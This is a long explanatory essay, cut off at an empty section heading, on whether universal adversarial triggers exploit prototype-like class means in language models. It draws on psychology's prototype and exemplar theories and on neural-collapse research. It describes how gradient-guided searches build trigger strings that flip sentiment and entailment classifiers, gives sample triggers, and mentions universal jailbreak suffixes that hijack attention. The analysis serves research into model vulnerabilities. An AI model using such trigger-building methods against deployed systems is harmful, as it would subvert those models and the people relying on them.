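# Do adversarial inputs exploit prototype-like category representations in language models?

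## What does it mean to say that an adversarial input exploits a prototype?

An adversarial input is designed to make a machine learning model err. Many adversarial inputs work only on the text or image an attacker built them for, but a short string of words called a universal trigger can push a language model toward the same error whatever text it accompanies. Researchers disagree about why triggers work. One explanation, borrowed from the psychology of categories, is that a model represents each category by a prototype, something like an average member, and that a trigger works because it approximates the prototype.

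*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives a harmless example, an attack on a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The researchers used a computer search to find words that would mislead the classifier, and barred sentiment words such as "awful" and "boring". The search found "zoning tapping fiennes". The classifier normally labelled 86.2% of positive reviews correctly, but only 29.1% when these three words were placed in front of each review.

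That classifier was a small recurrent network, but newer models have the same weakness. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) used a trigger of length five to cut the accuracy of DistilBERT, a compact transformer model, on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%. In tests for *FlipJev* (2026), a method of searching for such strings, fixed suffixes reversed a model's decision on 114 of 264 documents that the search had not used, while a neutral note in the same place reversed none.

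### How a text becomes a point in space

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the list has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so "cold" can have different vectors in "a cold drink" and "a cold performance". The vector at a given token position and layer is called a hidden state.

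The word "embedding" can mean a vector for a single token (a token embedding) or for a whole text (a text embedding). Pooling combines a text's token vectors into a text embedding. Mean pooling averages all of them, while last-token pooling keeps only the last. Mean pooling gave the best results in the tests for *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), a text embedding model. Some papers, including *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026), call the average of one text's token vectors a "centroid", but the centroid of a category is an average over many texts.

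Once texts are represented as points, we can measure how close two of them are by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the points. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between their vectors and ignores the vectors' lengths. Search systems usually use cosine similarity to match queries to documents (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). The two measures can disagree. In a toy example, Jurafsky and Martin count how often the words "a", "computer" and "pie" occur near certain other words. "Cherry" gets the vector [1, 0, 1], "strawberry" [0, 0, 2] and "information" [1, 1, 0]. By Euclidean distance, cherry is as far from information as from strawberry (1.41). By cosine similarity, it is closer to strawberry (0.71 against 0.50). A claim that a string is "near" a centre therefore means little unless it names the measure.

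The centre in question is usually a class mean. Take many texts with the same label, collect a vector *h* for each, and average them. If class *c* has N texts, its mean is

μ_c = (1/N) × (the sum of *h* over the N texts of class *c*).

Given the means, there is a very simple way to classify a new text, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write as

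label(*h*) = argmin over *c* of ‖*h* − μ_c‖.

The nearest-class-mean rule chooses the class *c* that minimises the distance from *h* to μ_c. It is about the simplest mathematical version of the idea that people judge things by comparing them with a typical case. Some models follow the rule by construction. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) built networks that average a few examples of each class to form a prototype, then label new items by the nearest prototype. These networks did substantially better with Euclidean distance than with cosine. Ordinary language models don't have the rule built in, so if one follows it, it must have learned to do so in training.

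### What makes a trigger universal

Suppose an attacker wants a model *f* to give one particular text *x* the target label *y*. The attacker needs a string *t* such that *f*(*t*; *x*) = *y*, where the semicolon means that the two are joined. The effect of *t* on other texts doesn't matter.

A universal trigger has a harder job. Wallace and colleagues define it by its objective, which is to find the *t* that minimises

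E over *x* in D of L(*y*, *f*(*t*; *x*)).

D is a set of inputs, such as all positive film reviews. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the target. E takes the average over D, so the trigger is the string with the lowest average loss toward the target. To find it, Wallace and colleagues start from a dummy string such as "the the the". They estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss most on a batch of inputs, swap them in, and repeat. "Universal" slightly overstates the result, since a low average does not require success on every text. With "zoning tapping fiennes" added, the model still labeled more than a quarter of the positive reviews correctly.

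The idea came from work on images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) computed a single faint pattern for each of six image classifiers. Adding the pattern to images not used to compute it changed the label of 78% to 94% of them, depending on the classifier. Such patterns seem to differ in kind from those made for one image. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found that universal patterns have two properties closer to human perception, semantic locality and spatial invariance, which the one-image patterns lack.

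The search scores a string only by the output it produces, not by its closeness to a prototype. If triggers turn out to lie near class means, that is therefore a fact about the model.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

The statement that a trigger "exploits a prototype" bundles together three claims:

1. Representation: the model summarises categories by centres and decides by nearness to them.
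2. Reachability: a short string can land near a centre, or move other inputs toward it.
3. Cause: this is why the trigger works.

The claim that a category has a mean hidden state is almost empty, because any set of vectors has a mean, even the hidden states of all reviews written on a Tuesday. The representation claim matters only if the model's output depends on nearness to the means, and being able to read the category off the hidden states doesn't show that it does. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the direction in hidden-state space that best detects a concept with the direction that best changes the model's behaviour when added to the hidden state. For truthfulness and sentiment in three current models, the two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A concept can therefore be easy to detect along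 a direction that is not the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

Even if the representation claim is true, reachability could still fail. A class mean is an average over many complete texts, and it may not match the vector of any actual text. The attacker also has to work with whole tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion three-token strings, but each string gives only one point in a space of hundreds of dimensions, and there is no guarantee that any of these points falls close to a given mean.

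Even if a trigger string can reach the prototype, its position may not explain why the attack works. The string might lie very close to the negative mean when a model reads it alone, yet flip positive reviews to negative without moving them near that mean. To establish cause, researchers have to intervene. They could cancel the part of the trigger's effect that moves inputs toward the mean and check whether the attack still works. They could also look for strings that lie equally close to the mean but don't flip reviews.

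### Rival explanations

The most awkward rival for the prototype account comes out of the nearest-class-mean rule itself. Snell and colleagues point out that, with squared Euclidean distance, the rule is linear. Expanding the square gives

−‖*h* − μ_c‖² = −*h*·*h* + 2μ_c·*h* − μ_c·μ_c.

The term *h*·*h* is the same for every class, so it cannot affect the choice. With two classes, the label depends only on how far *h* lies along the difference-of-means direction, the vector from one class mean to the other. A trigger can therefore flip a label by pushing *h* along that direction without bringing it closer to either mean. Suppose the positive mean is at (1, 0), the negative mean is at (−1, 0) and a positive review is at (1, 5). A trigger that shifts the review by (−8, 0) moves it to (−7, 5), which is 7.8 from the negative mean and 9.4 from the positive one. The label becomes negative, even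 though the review was only 5.4 from the negative mean before the shift.

There is good evidence that such directions matter in real models. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, took pairs of phrases from film reviews, one positive and one negative, and swapped only the component of the hidden state along a single sentiment direction. This reversed the model's judgement in 53.5% of cases when the direction had been trained for its effect on the output, and in 17.4% when it was the plain difference-of-means direction.

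Moving a text along a single direction also leaves most of its position unchanged. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, wrote matched texts that describe the same event with a good and a bad outcome, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. On average the differences point the same way, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. But removing that shared direction from individual differences left 83% to 91% of their length. Pushing a text along the sentiment direction therefore does not come close to making it a typical member of the other class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues likewise explain their image patterns without referring to category centres. The shortest paths from many different images across the classifier's decision boundary point in a small set of shared directions. A random combination of 100 of these directions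 fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same size.

Another explanation is that certain words may occur more often with one label in the training data, and the model may have learned the correlation. Wallace and colleagues found this in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The word "nobody" is strongly associated with contradiction in the training data. When the second sentence did follow from the first, placing "nobody" in front of it made one model label 99.43% of the pairs as contradictions. Words that the researchers picked only by counting how often they occurred with each label, with no search, worked nearly as well. These correlations do not explain every attack. Triggers built the same way against question-answering models did poorly, and the suffixes in *FlipJev* needed particular words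 in a particular order, since altered versions flipped at most 4% of the documents.

A trigger may also capture the model's attention, so that the rest of the input has little effect on the output. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found that the more requests a suffix works on, the more it dominates the last tokens before a chat model's reply. Subhash and colleagues had found no conclusive evidence that DistilBERT gives triggers disproportionate attention when it classifies sentiment, so the effect may depend on the model or the task.

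Some of these explanations can be true together. A word that correlates with a label has to act through something inside the model, which might be a direction or even a centre. Captured attention might be how a review's representation ends up near a class mean. The sharpest conflict is between moving toward a centre and only moving along a direction, because we can measure the distance to the class mean before and after adding the trigger.

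### A string alone and a string attached to a text

That measurement can give very different results depending on what text the model is given. One option is to give it the trigger alone, as though it were a complete text, and see where the resulting vector lies. The other is to compare a review's vector with and without the trigger, which gives the shift. Suppose a classifier uses mean pooling, a review has 30 tokens, and a three-token trigger lies exactly on the negative mean. If the review's own token vectors did not change, the trigger would supply 3 of the 33 vectors in the average and move the review's vector one eleventh of the way to the negative mean. Any larger movement would have to come from attention altering the review's own token vectors.

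Subhash and colleagues conjecture that a GPT-2 trigger behaves like a vector in the region of the text it was made to produce. They embedded their triggers alone, without user text. This is easier to defend for GPT-2 than for a film-review classifier, because a sentiment trigger is always attached to a review, whereas Wallace and colleagues got similar results when they optimised their GPT-2 trigger without user text.

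Research on images gives some evidence that the two measurements agree for universal attacks. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fed a classifier an image, a pattern, and the sum of the two. With a universal pattern aimed at a chosen class, the output for the sum closely followed the output for the pattern alone and depended very little on the image. A pattern made for one image behaved like noise when fed in alone, and formed the features of the target class only when combined with that image. The agreement may be weaker in text, because a token's hidden state depends on its neighbours, and a trigger that looks like a clear case of a category on its own may look different in front of a review.

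## What does prototype theory say about human categories, and do language models show the same pattern?

For a long time, the standard view was that a category has a definition. A triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, and every figure that meets this definition is equally a triangle. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that everyday categories such as games have no defining conditions. Chess and football are both contests, and football and skipping are both exercise, but no single feature is common to all games. Wittgenstein called these overlaps a family resemblance. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, his point was that people impose a definition that suits their goals on a category when they use it. He did not conclude that resemblance makes something a game. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists took up the idea of resemblance and asked whether people sort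 things by comparing them with a typical case.

### The unseen average

Michael Posner and Steven Keele published the best-known early experiment in 1968. They started from random patterns of nine dots, which they called prototypes, and made distorted copies by moving the dots. Volunteers learned to sort the copies into groups, one for each prototype, without seeing the prototypes. When tested afterwards, they sorted the prototypes about as accurately as the copies they had practised on, and more accurately than new copies. The natural explanation is that they had averaged the patterns without knowing it. People must also remember something about individual patterns, because in experiments of this type they generally do best on the ones they practised.

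Dot patterns have an average because the experimenter built them around one. To find out whether everyday categories have a similar structure, Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 students to list the attributes of 20 members of each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing). Other people had already rated how well each member fitted their idea of its category, the usual measure of typicality. Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of members in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. A member's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights, so a chair scored highly if other furniture shared many of its attributes.

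The scores closely matched typicality, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons (1 means two orderings are identical, and values near 0 mean they are unrelated). The categories had almost no defining features. Four had a single attribute that applied to all 20 members, and the other two had none. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, compared with two for the five least typical.

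Rosch and Mervis also reported a study in which people rated the similarity of every pair of members in five of the categories. A statistical method turned the ratings into a map on which similar things lie close together. Members with higher family resemblance scores lay nearer the middle of the map, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95. The name of the category, such as "vehicle", also lay near the middle, close to the most typical members.

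Typicality affects much of what people do with categories. Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization* (1978), reviews evidence that people are faster to confirm that a typical member belongs to a category, that children learn typical members first, and that adults list them first. Typicality also affects whether a member's name can replace the category's name in a sentence. In a sentence about twenty or so birds perching on telephone wires, "sparrows" can replace "birds", but "turkeys" sounds ludicrous.

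Rosch nevertheless warned that "the prototype" of a natural category is "a convenient grammatical fiction". Psychologists have measured people's judgements of typicality, which many different mechanisms could produce. Rosch added that prototypes are not in themselves a theory of how people represent, process or learn categories.

Her review also complicates the idea of the prototype as an average. Typical members share many attributes with their own category and few with neighbouring categories. These two properties occur together in natural categories, but when experimenters separate them in artificial categories, either one is enough to produce typicality effects. Something can therefore be a good example partly because it is far from the alternatives, which fits the idea of a direction between categories better than the idea of a centre.

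Rosch's group also overlaid the outlines of several objects and drew their average shape. People could identify the average of several cars, but not the average of several kinds of vehicle. "Negative film review" is a broad category like "vehicle", so its mean may not look much like any real review.

### One summary or many memories

In prototype theory, a person compares a new item with one summary of each category. Psychologists usually assume that similarity falls exponentially with distance. The prototype rule then picks the category *c* with the highest value of

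P_c(*h*) = exp(−β × d(*h*, μ_c)),

where d is the distance between the item *h* and the category mean μ_c, and β controls how quickly similarity falls. Since the exponential always gets smaller as the distance grows, this picks the same category as the nearest-class-mean rule.

Exemplar theory, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 and Robert Nosofsky generalised in the 1980s, has no summary. A person compares the new item with every remembered member and adds up the similarities:

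E_c(*h*) = sum over remembered members *x* of *c* of exp(−β × d(*h*, *x*)).

Medin and Schaffer originally measured the similarity of two items by comparing them feature by feature and multiplying the results, so one serious mismatch was enough to make the items dissimilar. Nosofsky expressed similarity in terms of distance. He also turned each category's summed similarity into a probability by dividing it by the total for all categories.

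The rules often agree, but not always. Suppose items differ only in length. Category A has members of 1 cm and 11 cm (mean 6 cm), and category B has members of 7 cm and 9 cm (mean 8 cm). With β = 1, the rules give the following results for two new items.

| New item | Distance to A's mean | Distance to B's mean | Summed similarity to A | Summed similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 0 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
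| 11 cm | 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

The prototype rule puts the 6 cm item in A because it is exactly average for A, although neither member of A is close to that length. The exemplar rule puts it in B. The exemplar rule puts the 11 cm item in A, which has a member of exactly that length, while the prototype rule puts it in B. If a language model worked like exemplar theory, an attacker who aimed a string at a class mean might therefore miss. It would be better to aim at a crowded part of the class.

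Rosch and Mervis's data cannot tell us which theory is right, and a short calculation shows why. Write each member *i* as a list *x*_i, with a 1 for every attribute it has and a 0 for every attribute it lacks. The number of attributes that two members share is then the dot product *x*_i·*x*_j. Adding up the weights of *i*'s attributes gives the same total as counting the attributes that *i* shares with each member in turn. For a category of N members with average list μ,

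family resemblance of *i* = sum over *j* of *x*_i·*x*_j = N × (*x*_i·μ).

The sum over *j* adds up the similarities to each member, as in exemplar theory. The expression on the right measures similarity to the members' average, as in prototype theory. The two are equal because the dot product is linear. They differ only if similarity falls off nonlinearly with distance, as in the exponential formulas, so that near members count for much more than distant ones.

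Posner and Keele's result is ambiguous for a similar reason, since an unseen prototype lies close to many remembered patterns. *Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning* instead used people's similarity ratings for pairs of dot patterns to look for a difference of degree. Comparing items with a prototype produces a steep typicality gradient, meaning that items become much worse examples as they move away from the centre. Comparing items with members scattered around the centre produces a flat gradient, because even an item at the centre is some distance from every member.

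### When the best example is not the average

In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman reported a problem for both theories. They found typicality effects even in categories with exact definitions, such as odd numbers. People rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447. But people know that 447 is just as odd as 3, so typicality ratings alone cannot show that people decide membership by typicality.

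Defenders of prototypes usually reply that how typical an item is of a category is a separate question from whether it belongs to the category. This seems right, but it makes typicality ratings much weaker evidence for the theory. The same distinction can apply to a language model, so a model whose hidden states reproduced human typicality ratings perfectly might still use some other rule to classify text.

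Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised a different problem in 1981, which is that prototypes don't combine well. A guppy is a poor example of a pet and a poor example of a fish, but an excellent example of a pet fish. The simplest way to combine graded categories comes from fuzzy logic, a version of logic that allows partial membership:

typicality as a pet fish = min(typicality as a pet, typicality as a fish).

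Under this rule, a guppy can never be a better example of a pet fish than it is of a pet. Averaging the two prototypes doesn't obviously help, because the midpoint between a dog and a trout need not be close to a guppy. Later theorists proposed that one word modifies particular attributes of the other's prototype, so "red" changes the colour of a typical apple but not its shape. This works less well when the meaning depends on background knowledge. *Concepts and Categorization*, a review of the field, gives the example of a "trout flashlight", presumably a flashlight for catching trout, and describes combining concepts as a major research challenge.

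In 1985, Lawrence Barsalou raised the objection that matters most for adversarial strings. He studied categories that people form to serve a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. The best diet food has as few calories as possible, not the average number for diet foods. For categories like this, closeness to an ideal predicted people's typicality ratings, but closeness to the average did not. The average did matter for ordinary categories such as birds.

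The hypothesis about language models is precise enough to test because it defines the prototype as the class mean. Rosch used the word more broadly, for whatever people judge to be the clearest cases, so an ideal could also count as a prototype. But an ideal lies at the far end of some dimension rather than at the average. If "negative review" works like "diet food", the best example is the most damning review possible, and a string could move past the class mean while becoming a better example of the class.

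### Language models recover many human categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on classic psychological data. They digitised three studies from the 1970s, two of them by Rosch, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the test requires access to a model's embeddings.

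The researchers grouped the items with k-means, an algorithm that starts with provisional centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats. They compared the groups with the human categories using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Token embeddings from the models' input layers averaged about 0.45, and hidden states from each model's best layer reached about 0.55.

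All the models did better than chance, but their agreement with human categories was far from perfect. Size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, which give every word a single fixed vector, did about as well as modern language models at their best, so much of the category structure seems to come from which words occur together in text. K-means uses only distances to averages, so its partial success suggests that many human categories form fairly compact clusters in these models.

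Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare prototypes and exemplars more directly in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave LLaMA3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, a description of an object and had it supply the word. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" should lead to "moon". Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat". Before each description, the model was given some completed examples to show it the task. The researchers then took the hidden state from the second-to-last layer just before the model produced the word.

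They then tried to sort 962 objects into 23 categories from THINGSplus, a set of human category labels. For the prototype rule, they removed one object, averaged the vectors of the remaining objects in each category, and assigned the removed object to the category with the nearest average. Repeated for every object, this was 90.87% accurate, compared with 87.46% for the exemplar rule. On an earlier set of category labels, the figures were 92.37% and 88.63%. The prototype rule did worse with older word vectors than with the model's, reaching only 77.86% with one set of fixed word vectors.

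This is decent evidence that class means are informative, but the 3.4-point lead over exemplars is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues divided each category's summed similarity by the number of its members, whereas Nosofsky's formula uses the undivided sum. Dividing means that a few very close neighbours do little to raise the score of a large and varied category, because its distant members lower the average. The exemplar rule also worked best with β = 100, with distance defined as one minus similarity, so a member with a similarity of 0.80 to the new object counts about 148 times (e⁵) as much as one with a similarity of 0.75. The comparison was therefore in effect between an average over the whole category and a small number of nearest neighbours.

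More importantly, the researchers, not the model, applied both rules. The model only had to produce a word, without choosing a category. Xu and colleagues point out that language models work token by token and do not necessarily draw on these representations when they generate text. So the 91% shows that researchers can identify the category from the hidden states, but not that the model itself uses nearness to a mean.

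### Typicality is harder to find

The results for typicality were much worse. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, for example between "robin" and "bird", and compared it with human typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT's token embeddings and below 0.15 for most decoder models, the type behind today's chatbots. The layers that best recovered categories matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

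These results are consistent with earlier work summarized in Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*. In 2021, Misra and colleagues tested language models with sentences such as "football is a sport" and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.41 with human typicality ratings.

Cosine similarity may be too crude because it lumps together everything in a vector. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tried a different measure on the same words and ratings. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features from a much longer list. For each pair of words, they counted the features active for both and divided by the number active for either. If the features correspond to meaningful properties, this is close to what Rosch and Mervis did with their students' lists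 of attributes.

Using the features instead of the original hidden states didn't help. Their correlations with human typicality were near zero in most categories, and they were usually somewhat worse at recovering category boundaries. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, but the general pattern held in models of up to 27 billion parameters. Bolik and colleagues reused the data that Shani and colleagues had digitised, so their study checks the measure of similarity but doesn't add a second sample of human judgements.

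The features of combined words also did not simply add up. Bolik and colleagues tested 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, and found that adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features that had been active for the noun. If the features simply added up, "yellow shovel" would keep the features for "shovel" and gain some new ones, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The result resembles Osherson and Smith's problem with pet fish. It also shows how much added words can change a model's representation of the words already there. A trigger added to a review might have a similar effect.

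Pedrotti and colleagues studied the probabilities that models assign to sentences, rather than the models' vectors. They asked 365 Italian speakers to name types of 187 everyday things, such as kinds of dog or glass. They treated the types that came to mind most readily as the most typical, which is reasonable but not the same as asking people to rate typicality. They then gave several open models a list of up to ten types and compared the probability of sentences ending in different category names. The best model picked the right category out of 187 in 98% of cases.

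That figure slightly overstates the models' ability, because the name of a type often contains the name of its category. The Italian for "Christmas tree" is *abete di Natale*, literally "Christmas fir", and the correct answer was "fir". When the models had to choose from 12 broader categories, such as plants and vehicles, the best score was only 64%, even though there were far fewer wrong answers.

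In the typicality test, the models had to choose between the types people named most and least readily in each category. An ordinary glass tumbler, for example, is a more typical glass than a shot glass. Guessing would give 50%. The best score was 73%, from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on categories for which people had named only a few types. On categories with many types, the same model scored 61%, and several smaller models scored below 50%. The models did better where the gap between the two types was larger in the human data, so they are at least somewhat sensitive to typicality. But because the test is based on probability, the scores also depend on how common a phrase is, which may raise or lower them.

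The gap is smaller when researchers ask a model to rate typicality directly. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT rated typicality about as well as human participants did, with figures of 0.60 to 0.64. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Shani and colleagues, because the model and the test were different. Still, the result suggests that a language model can contain a good deal of information about typicality that does not show up in the angle between its vectors for "robin" and "bird".

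Some of the missing gradation may lie along directions in the hidden states. Xu and colleagues also tried to predict human ratings on scales such as the size of animals. They subtracted the vector for a very small animal (an ant) from the vector for a very large one (a whale) and ranked the other animals along the resulting line. Across 52 combinations of category and scale, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. Hidden states can therefore represent differences of degree very well. The typicality tests failed to find a particular kind of gradation, organised around the name of the category.

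### Good boundaries without human typicality

Language models could still have prototypes, and the prototype explanation of adversarial strings could still hold, even if distances in the model don't follow human judgements of typicality. A nearest-class-mean rule only needs each item to be closer to its own category's mean than to any other. Suppose a robin is 3 units from a model's bird mean and 9 from its fish mean, while a penguin is 2 units from the bird mean and 8 from the fish mean. The rule labels both as birds, even though the penguin is closer to the bird mean and people consider robins more typical.

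Researchers also haven't measured quite what the hypothesis needs. Shani and colleagues present their typicality test as a test of whether typical items lie close to the centre of their category, but they measured similarity to the category's name. This would have made little difference for the people in Rosch and Mervis's study, because the name lay near the middle of the map. It might make a large difference in a language model, because the word "bird" occurs in different sentences from "robin" and "penguin", and its vector may be some way from the average of the model's vectors for birds. A more relevant test would rank the birds by their distance from that average and check whether the model becomes less certain of the category as the distance grows.

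If the weak correlations hold up when researchers measure distance to the mean, a string close to a model's centre for negative reviews would not have to read like a typical negative review. This would remove one objection to the prototype explanation, that no human would offer "zoning tapping fiennes" as a typical piece of criticism. But the explanation would also be harder to test, because researchers couldn't judge whether a string is prototypical by reading it and would have to measure hidden states.

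The concept of a prototype also loses some of its content when applied to language models. In Rosch's experiments, typicality judgements predicted how fast subjects responded, what they learned first and which words they would substitute for others. We cannot assume that a class mean in a language model has any of these connections until someone demonstrates them. Good category boundaries are just as compatible with the rival explanation based on directions. A model could separate birds from fish perfectly with a single straight boundary, whether or not anything special happened at the mean of either category.

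These studies also deal almost entirely with nouns for concrete objects, in models trained to predict text. The classifiers in the film-review attacks were trained on labelled examples, which can greatly change the geometry of a model's representations. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, the last-layer vectors of each class gather so tightly around the class mean that they barely vary within the class. Such a classifier would still have class centres and boundaries, but almost no typicality gradient.

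## Do a language model's internal states gather around class means?

A classifier often labels every training example correctly before training ends. Training can continue after that because the loss keeps falling as the network gives higher probabilities to the right labels. To study this late phase, Papyan and colleagues trained 480 image classifiers of three designs on seven standard image collections, with equal numbers of images in every class, and measured the hidden states in the last layer. The hidden states settled into a very regular pattern known as neural collapse.

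To describe the pattern, let C be the number of classes, and let m_c be the mean of class *c* measured from the average of all training examples. Neural collapse has four properties:

1. The members of each class gather at their class mean, so the spread within a class shrinks toward zero.
2. The vectors m_c become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1). Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and four form a tetrahedron.
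3. The last step of the network multiplies the hidden state by one weight vector w_c for each class. These weight vectors line up with the class means m_c, apart from an overall scale.
4. The network's choices agree with the nearest-class-mean rule.

The geometry explains why the classifier agrees with the nearest-class-mean rule. A linear classifier picks the class with the highest value of w_c·*h* + b_c, where b_c is a constant for each class. Suppose we measure *h* from the overall average too, and the constants are then the same for every class. Since w_c is proportional to m_c, the classifier picks the class with the highest m_c·*h*. Expanding the squared distance as before shows that the nearest mean is the one with the highest value of 2m_c·*h* − ‖m_c‖². If the means are equally long, ‖m_c‖² is the same for every class, so the two rules pick the same class even though the network never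 computes a distance.

If the class means differ in length, the two rules can pick different classes. Suppose class A has its mean at (1, 0), class B has its mean at (0, 3), and a hidden state lies at (1, 0.5). The hidden state is closer to A's mean, at a distance of 0.5, than to B's, at 2.7. But its dot product is 1 with A's mean and 1.5 with B's, so a classifier with weights proportional to the means picks B.

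With only two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, the rule still depends only on an input's position along the difference-of-means direction. Even complete neural collapse would therefore not rule out the rival explanation that triggers push inputs along that direction. Ordinary training examples would lie at the class means, but an attacked input could end up anywhere on the wrong side of the boundary.

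It is also unclear how far neural collapse extends beyond the training data. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, showed that a network can collapse on its training images but not on new ones. In several of their settings, more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new images, whereas Papyan and colleagues had found that accuracy and resistance to adversarial inputs improved as collapse progressed. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* says that inspection of deep networks does not support the idea that each class shrinks to a single "prototype" point. A review with a trigger in front of it is unlike anything in the training data, so we could infer little from collapse on the training set about where the review's hidden state lands.

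### Next-token prediction as classification

A language model is also a classifier, because it chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary. Each token is a class, and its members are the contexts that come before that token. The class for "cake", for example, contains every passage in the training text whose next word is "cake".

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that next-token prediction violates all the usual conditions for neural collapse. Class means can all be at equal angles to one another only if the number of classes is at most one more than the number of entries in a hidden state. On a flat sheet of paper, at most three points can all be the same distance apart. The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but hidden states with only 768 entries. Tokens also vary enormously in frequency. Many contexts have more than one possible next token, so the training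 error can never reach zero. Finally, developers usually stop training language models after at most a few passes through the data, long before the late phase in which image classifiers collapse.

To test how much of the pattern holds in language models, Wu and Papyan trained 230 models on TinyStories, a collection of about 2.1 million children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, 1 to 12 layers and hidden states of 64 to 1,024 entries, and they trained for up to ten passes through the stories. For each of the 29,233 distinct tokens in the stories, Wu and Papyan averaged the last-layer hidden states from which the model had to predict that token. The same text can precede different tokens. For example, over half of the text sequences start with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those continue with a comma.

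They also trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the random order of the training data. Comparing the copies shows whether collapse is associated with better predictions when model size and training time are fixed. In the table, R² is the share of variation in the copies' validation loss (prediction error on unseen stories) that each property accounts for.

| Property | Trend with larger models and more training | R² among the 21 copies |
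|---|---|---|
| Small spread within classes | Improves | 0.19 |
| Equal lengths of class means | Improves | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Equal angles between class means | Mostly worsens | 0.22 |
| Even spacing of class means on a sphere | Improves | 0.49 |
| Alignment of class means and weight vectors | No consistent trend with size | 0.32 |
| Agreement with the nearest-class-mean rule | Improves | 0.49 |

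Even spacing on a sphere is a looser condition than equal angles, and it remains possible when there are too many classes for the angles to be equal. The lack of a trend in alignment matters because the derivation of the nearest-class-mean rule depends partly on alignment. Larger models came closer to following the rule, but not in the simple way that image classifiers do.

The agreement results are this study's best evidence for the prototype account. Copies that agreed more with the nearest-class-mean rule on unseen stories also tended to predict them better, but this is a correlation among 21 copies of a two-layer model trained for a single pass. Wu and Papyan describe the agreement as far above chance, but with 29,233 tokens to choose from, even weak agreement would be far above chance. Agreement also differs from accuracy, since the model and the rule can agree on a wrong token.

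The class means can be hard to interpret. Wu and Papyan looked at 15 words with several meanings, such as "wave", "well" and "bat", in the most thoroughly trained model. For 13 of them, the class mean was closer than average to the centre of all the class means. A natural explanation is that "bat" follows some contexts about animals and others about baseball, so its mean falls between the two groups and represents neither. Word frequency might also contribute, because in other models the class means of common tokens tend to lie nearer the centre.

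The larger problem is that next-token classes are not concepts. Negative film reviews don't form a class because they don't all have the same next token. Classes and concepts match more closely if a prompt asks a chat model to name the sentiment of a review, because negative reviews then share the next token "negative". But the class for "negative" would also include contexts about blood tests and bank balances, so its mean may differ from the mean of negative reviews.

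Tests on BERT gave much worse results. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the nearest class mean to predict tokens from the whole vocabulary and reported scores of 0.1 to 0.7, apparently in per cent. However, BERT learned to fill in missing words, while the paper defined classes by the next token, so the low scores may be due more to the test than to BERT.

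### How much of the variation lies between categories

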